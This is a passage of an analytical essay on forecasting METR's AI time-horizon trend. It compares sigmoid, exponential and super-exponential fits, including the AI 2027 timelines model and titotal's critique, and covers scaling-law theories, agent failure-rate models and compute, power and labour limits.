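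Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early, beginning with this fit. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic.) United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out, and year after year energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off. These examples show that forecasters can be certain a limit exists and still be unable to predict when a trend will slow. Because the list contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. The essay also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since the last of three or four generations of engines reached its limit.

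The model with two abilities needs a separate test because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. The result for Opus 4.6 therefore could not distinguish between them. METR's long-run trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a doubling time of 196 days, gives about 3.6 hours for February 2026 and 6 hours for July. The model with two abilities and METR's long-run exponential both gave forecasts that were too low for Opus 4.6, so the result counts equally against both.

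By November the two forecasts differed enough to test. The form of the model limits how high its plateau could be. Reasoning ability was at half its maximum at its inflection point in June 2026, and base ability had passed its own inflection point in 2024, so each could at most double the time horizon from there. Together they could raise the 6 hours of early July to at most 24 hours. The model's plateau was probably closer to 12, because base ability should have been near its maximum by then. Astra's 40 hours is well above both figures. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly".

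This case is less decisive than the one against the simple fit. METR used new tasks for its November update and estimated most of the human completion times, and another upward revision of 55% would raise the limit from 24 hours to 37. The fitted dates now look wrong, but the idea behind them may still hold, since someone could fit the same model to the 2026 data and find a later inflection point for reasoning, or add a third ability that began in 2026. A model that can always be adjusted this way after the fact rules nothing out, so anyone who relies on it should say beforehand what would count as a new breakthrough and how much growth is left without one.

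### Growth made of successive breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues support their idea with a theorem about products of logistic curves. They write σ for the standard logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and multiply *k* copies of it whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

Well before its own inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ. Well after it, the factor is close to 1 and contributes no more growth. Before the first inflection point the product therefore grows like eᵏˣ. Each inflection point removes one factor from the growth, and after the last one the product stays between 1/4 and 1. In the middle phase it is roughly

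f(x) ≈ exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²].

The growth curve's logarithm is a parabola that flattens steadily until it peaks at the last inflection point. With three factors and a doubling time that starts at 4 months, doubling would slow to every 6 months, then every 12, and then growth would stop.

In METR's measurements, the doubling time has instead become shorter. The theorem proves that growth of this kind ends, but it does not explain why growth stayed exponential or accelerated before then. In the theorem, all the technologies contribute from the beginning, so none arrives later to replace those that fade.

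The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data does better here, because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂ × reasoning. This factor stays at 1 until the technology appears, then rises and levels off. A series of such factors can keep growth going at a steady rate. If each breakthrough eventually multiplies the time horizon by *M*, and a new one arrives every *T* months, the average doubling time is

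T / log₂ M.

In a hypothetical case, each breakthrough multiplies the time horizon by 16 and a new one comes every 16 months, so the time horizon doubles every four months on average. On a logarithmic graph the points would lie close to a straight line, and no one could tell from the line that its continuation depended on the next breakthrough. If none came, growth would still continue until the last breakthrough had taken full effect. If that breakthrough had only just begun to have an effect at 40 hours, it could raise the time horizon to 640 hours, or almost four working months, before growth stopped.

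Part of the argument holds even though the fitted dates fail. A forecaster who extends the exponential assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at about the same rate, and METR's data cannot test that assumption in advance. The assumption is more fragile if growth has few sources. If progress comes from two or three large advances, failing to find a successor to one of them would be enough to stop it. If it comes from hundreds of small improvements to data, training methods and software, it would stop only if they all faded at about the same time. Ge and colleagues count only two sources and admit there are others, such as better training data, which outsiders know too little about to separate.

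### A curve that reaches infinity

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and draw a curve that bends upward faster than the data justify. The best-known case is the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do all the programming of a leading AI company much faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers. One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level a superhuman coder would need. Co-author Eli Lifland set that level at 10 years, and co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

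They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned this description into an equation. If the initial doubling time is *T₀* and each doubling is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

T₀ [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

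However large *n* becomes, this sum never exceeds T₀/α. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Solving for the time horizon gives

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a central doubling time of 4.5 months. With α at 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

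| Months after the start | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years |

After a year the two curves differ by about a fifth, which is as hard to detect as the gap between an exponential and a logistic curve when the logistic has reached a fifth of its ceiling. Two years later, AI can do a week's work on one curve and several years' work on the other.

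titotal's main objection is that the authors had assumed the answer. The date of infinity, T₀/α, does not depend on the starting time horizon or on the level that a superhuman coder needs. A forecaster could start from a nanosecond and require a trillion years, and the curve would still get there in time. A Reddit user ran the model from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and its most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The fraction α decides almost everything, yet the authors had set it at exactly 10% in every simulation and given no reason for that figure.

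One of their arguments for an upward bend also had the effect backwards. They noted that companies had shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, from a rumoured 7 months for GPT-4 to about 1 month for Grok 3. But if two models come out 24 months apart and the delay has shrunk by 6 months, their developers finished them 30 months apart. A doubling time of 4 months measured by release dates would then be 5 months measured by completion dates, so the shrinking delay makes growth look faster than it is. According to titotal, Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

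### Six stories from the same points

To show how little past data constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 points. Both curves bent upward, had three adjustable parameters, and fitted almost equally well. One used the formula above with α at 8.38%, and its time horizon became infinite before 2030. The other sped up more gently and gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why some points should count for more than others, and endorsed none of them. The table gives the dates at which each reaches the levels that Jurkovic and Lifland had set for a superhuman coder.

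| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* model with Jurkovic's central figures | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth stops at a 10-hour ceiling | Never | Never |

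Astra's time horizon of a working week, at only 50% reliability, has since ruled out the two fastest curves. METR's long-run exponential has turned out too slow. The forecast that the 2024–25 pace would continue has done best so far, and METR's November update found a doubling time close to the one from those years. Astra's result doesn't necessarily rule out the 10-hour ceiling, which applies to the 80% time horizon. If Astra's 50% and 80% time horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, as GPT-5's do, its 80% time horizon is about 7 hours. But a logistic curve at 70% of its ceiling grows at only 30% of its original rate, and METR found no such slowdown.

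Supporters and critics of *AI 2027* had also been judging it by the wrong curve. A graph on its website showed the time horizon rising much faster in 2025 than it did in the model. A commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario, because the graph showed 4 hours by the end of that year. With the model's central figures, the formula gives about 65 minutes nine months after the start. titotal had pointed out that the graph did not come from the model, and its makers later found that an error in their code had made it steeper.

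### The reply

The AI Futures Project, which had published the model, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One of them affected how much AI would speed up AI research. The code interpolated this speed-up so poorly that, when titotal ran the model backwards, AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had helped researchers by 3% to 30%. Correcting the error made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with corrections that others had suggested, it moved the median with Lifland's figures from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

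The authors liked the six stories and agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their curve. But they kept the curve and said they should have given it more weight than the original 45%. They replied to the objection about nanoseconds that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI systems already are, not on the date. A forecaster who lowers the starting time horizon should therefore also lengthen the initial doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This answers the objection for the curve, but the original model treated the two numbers as separate inputs.

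Their main argument is that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential if developers can build an AI system better than people at tasks of every length with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms). Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, because no task that a person could finish would be too long for it. titotal had objected that an infinite time horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that a person needs infinite time to finish. The authors had also expressed doubt in their original write-up, because METR grades success in absolute terms and people too fail more often on longer tasks. They later addressed this doubt with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times as fast. If this programmer can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success, a 1.6% chance per attempt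 is enough for 80% overall. Both conditions are hard to meet in a project that takes years, because the attempts would probably share mistakes and a flaw might not show until much later.

Even if the argument is right about where the curve ends up, it gives little information about the years before. The curve could follow an exponential closely up to a very high level and only then start rising faster. The authors consider such a late turn possible but less likely than a gradual one. They reason that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning and correcting errors, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and that the formula bends the curve upward too early.

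METR's data offer a partial check. In METR's formula, the log odds of success fall by β each time a task doubles in length. The time horizon can become infinite only if β drops to zero or if tasks beyond some length stop getting harder. If β were dropping, the 50% and 80% time horizons would move further apart, but METR reports very similar trends for both. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a single β for all 26 AI systems predicted results on left-out tasks better than a separate β for each system. Both results are what we would expect if β were not changing much, but neither covers tasks longer than about 30 hours.

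### When the upward curves will separate

A shorter doubling time can also come from a single jump to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 estimates, describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

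Astra came out about 18 months after the starting point of the *AI 2027* model. Its inferred 80% time horizon is 7 hours. The curve with shrinking doublings predicts almost exactly that, at 7.2 hours, while the exponential in the table predicts only 4. But if the errors are as large as those for Opus 4.6, the result is only about 1.6 times as likely under the first curve as under the second. An exponential with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives 8 hours, which fits just as well as the curve with shrinking doublings.

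The two explanations imply different doubling times from here on. On the *AI 2027* curve, a doubling that begins at time t takes T₀ − αt, which is 4.5 months at the start, 2.7 months at Astra's release and 1.5 months a year later. Over that year the time horizon would grow 48-fold, compared with tenfold if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months. If a measurement in the autumn of 2027 fell on one of these curves, it would favour that curve over the other by about 20 to 1, provided METR had long enough tasks to make the measurement. On the faster curve, the 80% time horizon would by then be about two working months.

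## Does any theory predict continued exponential growth?

No theory derives the growth of the time horizon from first principles, but there is a conditional argument that it will be exponential. If a model's failure rate falls as a power of the resources put into it, and those resources grow exponentially, the time horizon also grows exponentially. The argument has four steps, with very different kinds of support.

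| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| From calendar time to inputs (computing power, data, algorithms) | A past trend, and the assumption that it continues |
| From inputs to prediction error | A fitted regularity, with several partial theories |
| From prediction error to success on tasks | Mostly assumption, with fitted curves for some tasks |
| From success on tasks to the time horizon | A fitted curve, with one simple theory of its shape |

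### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links this error to the resources used in training. The usual form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

*L* is the prediction error on new text, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the error from too small a model, and B/Dᵇ is the error from too little data. Researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* by training many models of different sizes. Enlarging only the model does not reduce B/Dᵇ, so developers usually increase the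 training data too.

The law describes diminishing returns. If *a* is 0.3, a realistic value for language models, a model ten times as large has half the size-related error. If that error starts at 0.8, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so each increase reduces the error by half as much as the one before. Even if *N* and *D* grow exponentially over time, *L* falls ever more slowly towards *E*. A graph of prediction error would level off while the time horizon went on doubling.

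Nothing guarantees that the exponents in a scaling law stay the same at larger scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that different experiments give different slopes and treats the law as a local description of the data, not a theorem.

### Why prediction error might follow a power law

The oldest of the main explanations is based on the geometry of data. Bahri and colleagues, like Sharma and Kaplan, showed that a power law follows if the data lie on a smooth surface with a limited number of dimensions. If *D* examples are spread over a surface with *d* dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). The error of a model that fills in these gaps depends on their size, so it also falls as a power of *D*. In ten dimensions, halving the gaps takes about a thousand times as many examples. But *On the origin of neural scaling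 laws* (2026) points out that text consists of separate tokens with no obvious smooth surface, so the explanation may not apply to language models.

Michaud and colleagues instead proposed that a model learns separate skills, which they call quanta, starting with the most useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises the argument. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and each missing skill adds the same error whenever it is needed. After a model learns *n* skills, its remaining error is the sum of the frequencies of the skills it lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^−α.

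If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its size, *a* equals α. Adding data is less effective, because a model needs a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it. The number of skills with enough examples grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), so *b* is α/(1+α). If α is 0.3, *b* is about 0.23.

This theory's weakness is that it derives a power law in the error by assuming one in the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of the idea for several simplified learning problems. It also cites experiments in which models trained on random walks through graphs followed a power law even though the data contained no obvious power law.

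Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. A model represents features of its input as directions in an *m*-dimensional space, where *m* is the network's width. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/*m*, so the resulting error should halve when the width doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with open-weight language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the exponent for the number of parameters is about 0.3.

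The match is encouraging, but the supporting measurements concern the network's output layer and don't show what causes errors in the rest of the network. The predicted exponent also depends on the data, and can differ from 1 when some features are much more common than others. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to how error falls during training. In its simplified model without superposition, the exponent depends on the statistics of both the data and the network's channels.

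Cagnetta and colleagues went further than the other theories by predicting the exponent for data from measurements of the text itself. Tokens that are *n* places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as n^−β. A sample of *D* tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D, which hides any weaker correlation. Setting the two equal shows that a model can learn to use tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/2β). Looking further back makes the next token more predictable, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^−γ. Combining the two gives

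L − E ∝ D^(−γ/2β).

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was about 0.325, so doubling the distance a model can use removes about 20% of the avoidable error. For Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265, so doubling the distance removes 17%.

The predicted slopes closely matched the errors of small models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. They adjusted no constants to make the formula fit, although they estimated γ from the errors of trained models. The theory covers only training limited by data, and it assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

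Each mechanism implies its own breaking point.

| Explanation | When the power law should break |
|---|---|
| Geometry of data | The gaps between examples contain nothing more to learn, or new data add dimensions |
| Skills in order of frequency | Rare skills stop following the assumed frequencies, or developers repeat old data, which adds no new rare skills |
| Superposition | The network has about as many dimensions as features, so they no longer need to overlap |
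| Correlations in text | The model can't take in text as long as the distances its data would let it learn from |

None of these theories gives a date for its breaking point. A break could also be an improvement, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite work in which carefully selected training data made error fall faster than a power law. All four theories explain only prediction error, not the rest of the chain.

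### From a power law to an exponential

The step from errors to task length needs a model of how tasks fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The probability of success on a task with human time *t* is then

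P(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, h = ln 2/λ. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

Now suppose the failure rate falls as a power of effective compute *C*, so that λ is proportional to C^−κ, and effective compute multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years,

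h(t) = h₀ × g^(κt),

and the doubling time in years is ln 2/(κ ln g). The power law has diminishing returns, but exponentially growing inputs make up for them. If κ is 0.5, the time horizon doubles each time effective compute quadruples.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, which requires κ to be about 0.52. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year, which requires κ to be 1. The post also cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power alone grew three- to fourfold a year. With 3.5-fold growth, κ would have to be 0.95 for the original doubling time and 1.84 for the more recent one.

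The exponent nearly doubled on either measure, so a single power law with steady inputs doesn't fit the whole period. The post's explanation is that companies expanded reinforcement learning, which improved their models without making total computing costs rise faster. Growth in effective compute may also have sped up. Researchers estimate the gain from better algorithms by how much less computing power a new method needs for the same result, so effective compute partly measures progress instead of explaining it.

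*A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar argument with data in place of compute. It treats a long task as a collection of subtasks, and the failure rate as the share of subtasks that the agent hasn't learned to do. Developers have trained models on exponentially growing amounts of data, so a steady decline in the failure rate would imply a power law between failure rate and data. GPT-5 either consistently succeeds or consistently fails at most tasks near its time horizon, which fits this idea better than the idea that failures are random slips.

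The essay compares the gain in understanding to the difference between Moore's law and Wright's law, which says that each doubling of total production lowers costs by a similar percentage. Wright's law ties improvement to production rather than to dates, as Moore's law does, so it can also predict what happens when production slows. But the essay calls its account of why failure rates fall a best guess, and the account doesn't directly explain why a trained model does better when it reasons for longer.

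### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord's model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Solving for the task length with an 80% chance of success shows that the 80% time horizon should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% time horizon, whatever the failure rate. For GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, this gives about 13 hours.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) provides a test on other tasks. Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. Holmes and Schmitt analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 problems, and used the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times as the human time for each problem. The table shows the 80% time horizon divided by the 50% time horizon.

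| AI system | METR's tasks | Project Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 0.32 |

All three ratios on METR's tasks are below the prediction. On Project Euler, the ratio is above the prediction for 18 of the 19 systems for which Holmes and Schmitt list both horizons, and the median is about 0.49. GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are below the prediction on METR's tasks and above it on Project Euler, so an AI system's ratio depends on the tasks.

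The very low ratio for Opus 4.6 is partly a product of the method. Failures on easy tasks inflate its 50% time horizon and lower its 80% one, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in human times have the same effects on a leading model's results. Correcting for these errors raises the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.17, and using a curve with the same slope for every model gives 0.19. Both are still well below 0.32.

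GPT-5.4's near-perfect match on Project Euler is also fragile, because its ratio drops to 0.16 if the human times come from the 50 fastest solvers instead of the five fastest. Holmes and Schmitt also sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted the constant-rate curve directly. The curve explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups, but only 47% for GPT-5.1. They consider Project Euler an imperfect test because a problem often depends on one good idea instead of a long chain of steps.

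Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ].

The scale *s* sets how long the tasks can be, and the shape *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values of *k* of around 0.6 for AI systems on METR's tasks and 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. The median ratio on Project Euler would require a *k* of about 1.6.

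The derivation of exponential growth still holds after this change as long as *k* stays the same from model to model. If *s* grows as a power of effective compute, every time horizon does too. Ord reports that *k* changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from the scale. The choice of curve matters more for work that needs very high reliability. The 99% time horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

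A low *k* also doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can also produce a low *k*. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant during each task but higher on some kinds of task than on others. Nearly all its successes on long tasks then come from the kinds with low failure rates, so its average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single exponential would. When Zhao simulated constant failure rates that varied between tasks, a Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53.

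Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much success depends on the task. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For some leading models, the results suggested that failure rates rose. This second finding was less stable, and in METR's newer data it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

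Zhao's experiments raise a deeper problem for any fixed failure rate, because models failed more often on the same steps when the chain was longer. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was given chains of simple calculations with 24 or 48 steps, the first 24 of which were identical. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

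These results come from small models on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's software tasks. But they show that a task can be harder than its individual steps would suggest. If longer software projects also make each step harder, halving the failure rate on today's tasks will not double the time horizon.

### From prediction error to finished tasks

The derivation depends on the failure rate falling as a power of effective compute, but the theories in this section explain only why *prediction error* falls that way. The failure rate would too if it were proportional to the avoidable prediction error, L − E.

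That would follow from the skills theory if real tasks needed skills as often as training text does, because avoidable error would then measure how often a model lacks a skill it needs. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so if *N* and *D* grow at the same rate, each grows as the square root of compute. With *a* and *b* near 0.3, avoidable error then falls as C^−0.15, and a tenfold increase in effective compute removes only about 30% of it. The time horizon would grow 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years.

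METR's measured doubling times are three to seven times shorter. To match the original trend, the failure rate would have to fall as about the 3.5th power of avoidable error, and to match the recent one, as nearly the 7th power. No theory here explains either exponent. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the gap, because it improves a model's performance on tasks without making it better at predicting text.

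The same trained model can also have very different time horizons depending on how it is run. On Project Euler, Holmes and Schmitt report a 50% time horizon of 0.56 hours for GPT-5 alone and 1.44 hours when additional software broke problems down and managed its attempts. Grok 4 Fast's rose from 0.32 hours to 1.73 hours. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the numbers of attempts differed and some of the software could learn whether an answer was right and try again.

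Even when better prediction improves each step, success on a whole task can rise suddenly. If a task needs 100 correct steps and the steps fail independently, 95% reliability per step gives a 0.6% chance of success. At 99% the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A forecaster who tested only the weaker models would see scores near zero and have little basis for predicting the jump.

Some evidence supports multiplying success rates in this way. Holmes and Schmitt cite a benchmark of mathematics problems that each combine several skills. The success rate on these problems was close to the product of the success rates for the separate skills. But they also cite puzzle experiments in which performance collapsed as the puzzles became more complex.

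Direct attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported predicting the model's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Larger models had been doing worse on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

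Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data from a wider range of cases in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of them. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. A forecaster with a good scaling law for prediction error may therefore still be unable to say when a model will succeed at a particular kind of work.

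The last link, from success on tasks to a time horizon, adds a smaller uncertainty. Another flat region like the one Nguyen and Fithian found could temporarily change the growth of the horizon, measured in hours, even if every other link held exactly.

### Growth while the inputs last

The table applies the formula for the doubling time to three rates of growth in effective compute, using the exponents that match METR's original and recent trends.

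| Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time if κ = 0.52 | Doubling time if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.5-fold | 39 months | 21 months |

The time horizon grows exponentially in every row, but the pace varies by a factor of more than ten across the table. If effective compute grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the time horizon would no longer grow exponentially. With κ at 1, it would eventually gain about the same number of hours every year.

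The formula also allows growth to speed up. If another training method doubled κ again while effective compute grew tenfold a year, the time horizon would double in less than two months. The theory therefore supports continued exponential growth only if inputs keep growing by a steady percentage and the fitted exponents hold. The exponent linking effective compute to the time horizon has already changed once since METR's trend began.

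## What could slow the growth or speed it up?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. To keep that up, developers have to pay for more chips, find electricity for them and hire people who can use them well. Each of these inputs has its own limit, but AI systems now do part of the research, which helps offset those limits.

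### Money, chips and electric power

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If spending kept tripling each year, it would pass $1.3 trillion in 2029. Only revenue, or investors' faith in future revenue, can pay for that. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same.

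Chips set a similar limit on each company. The leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Their share of the total must rise for this to continue, and it cannot rise past 100%. A hypothetical company that started with a tenth of the world's AI chips and tripled its stock every year, while the world total doubled, would see its share grow 1.5-fold a year and reach 100% in under six years. Well before then, the company would have to slow to the pace at which factories make chips.

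OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030, while the whole United States now uses somewhat under 500 on average. Growth in power capacity will almost certainly slow before 2030, though computing power can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt.

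The length of training runs is a nearer limit. It has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects runs for the largest models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Epoch also estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, which implies a larger fall, to 2.9-fold. Developers could compensate by training on more chips at once, but they would then reach the limits on money, chips and power sooner.

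### Data and research labour

Data is harder to express as a single growth rate, because developers now use two different kinds. The supply of human-written text grows slowly, and training on the same text again teaches a model few new rare skills. The other kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and developers need only tasks and a way to score them. This turns much of the shortage of data into a shortage of computing power and good tasks.

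Research labour has grown more slowly than computing power. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and dprkay (2026) guesses in a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold. New experts take years to train. AI agents can fill some of the gap. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In its October securities filing, the company put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

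This labour also costs money. dprkay reads from an OpenAI graph that the AI use of a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. If the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, five more doublings would bring the cost to $24,000 per researcher per day. At the same pace, that would take six months.

### What slower computing growth would do

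Halving the growth rate of effective compute means that it takes two years to grow tenfold instead of one. If the exponent stays the same, a four-month doubling time for the time horizon then becomes eight months. Starting from 40 hours, the time horizon would reach 320 hours after two years instead of 2,560. Going from tenfold to fivefold growth a year is a smaller slowdown, because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of yearly growth. It would lengthen a four-month doubling time only to 5.7 months.

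The effect of a chip shortage depends on whether algorithms, the other part of effective compute, would go on improving without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would not. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement makes the next harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

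*A* is the gain from better algorithms, *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, λ is the return to more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of computing power then halves the growth rate of *A*, and the time horizon grows half as fast.

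Whitfill and colleagues also modelled a case in which progress depends on researchers as well as experiments. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while growth in computing power halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45%. In the first row of the table, algorithms instead keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the paper's central estimate, while growth in training compute slows from fivefold.

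| When growth in computing power halves | A four-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve as fast as before | 5.6 months |
| Algorithms slow down, but staff keeps growing | 7.3 months |
| Algorithms slow down in proportion | 8 months |

The 3.5-fold estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

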